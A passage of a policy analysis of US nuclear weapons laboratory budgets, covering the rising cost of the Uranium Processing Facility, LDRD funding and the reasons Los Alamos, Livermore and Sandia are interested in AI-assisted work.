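The laboratories' budgets have also fallen before, between 2006 and 2010. The cost of large factories could cause the next fall. In December 2024 DOE raised the cost of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee to $10.35 billion and moved its completion to January 2032. It blamed suppliers, labour shortages, inflation and its own optimistic planning. If the pit plants run over budget while NNSA's total budget grows by only 2 percent a year, research will be one of the easier things to cut.

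A careful director might therefore build up AI now as insurance, as resource dependence theory predicts. But that motive could explain almost any new project in a good budget year. The explanation would be more convincing if directors spent money they controlled on AI work that nobody had ordered.

The laboratories may soon have more LDRD money to spend, because it grows with the budget. A 5 percent LDRD charge on the whole $3 billion increase in weapons money would raise about $150 million a year, more than the entire AI grant in the 2025 law. Construction money and cuts by Congress would reduce that sum. Los Alamos's plan to use the Veritas supercomputer for LDRD projects is some evidence that its leaders want AI research beyond what sponsors have ordered, but they can afford it largely because the weapons programme is growing.

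The weapons mission is therefore enough to sustain Los Alamos and Livermore in 2027, and it falls short at Sandia only because Sandia has long had other customers. The premise that the mission is not enough was more accurate in the early 1990s and in the lean years after 2006, and it could become accurate again. For now, the laboratories' workload explains their interest in faster AI-assisted work better than worry about money does, since NNSA would want its warheads and pits sooner even if no director had that worry.
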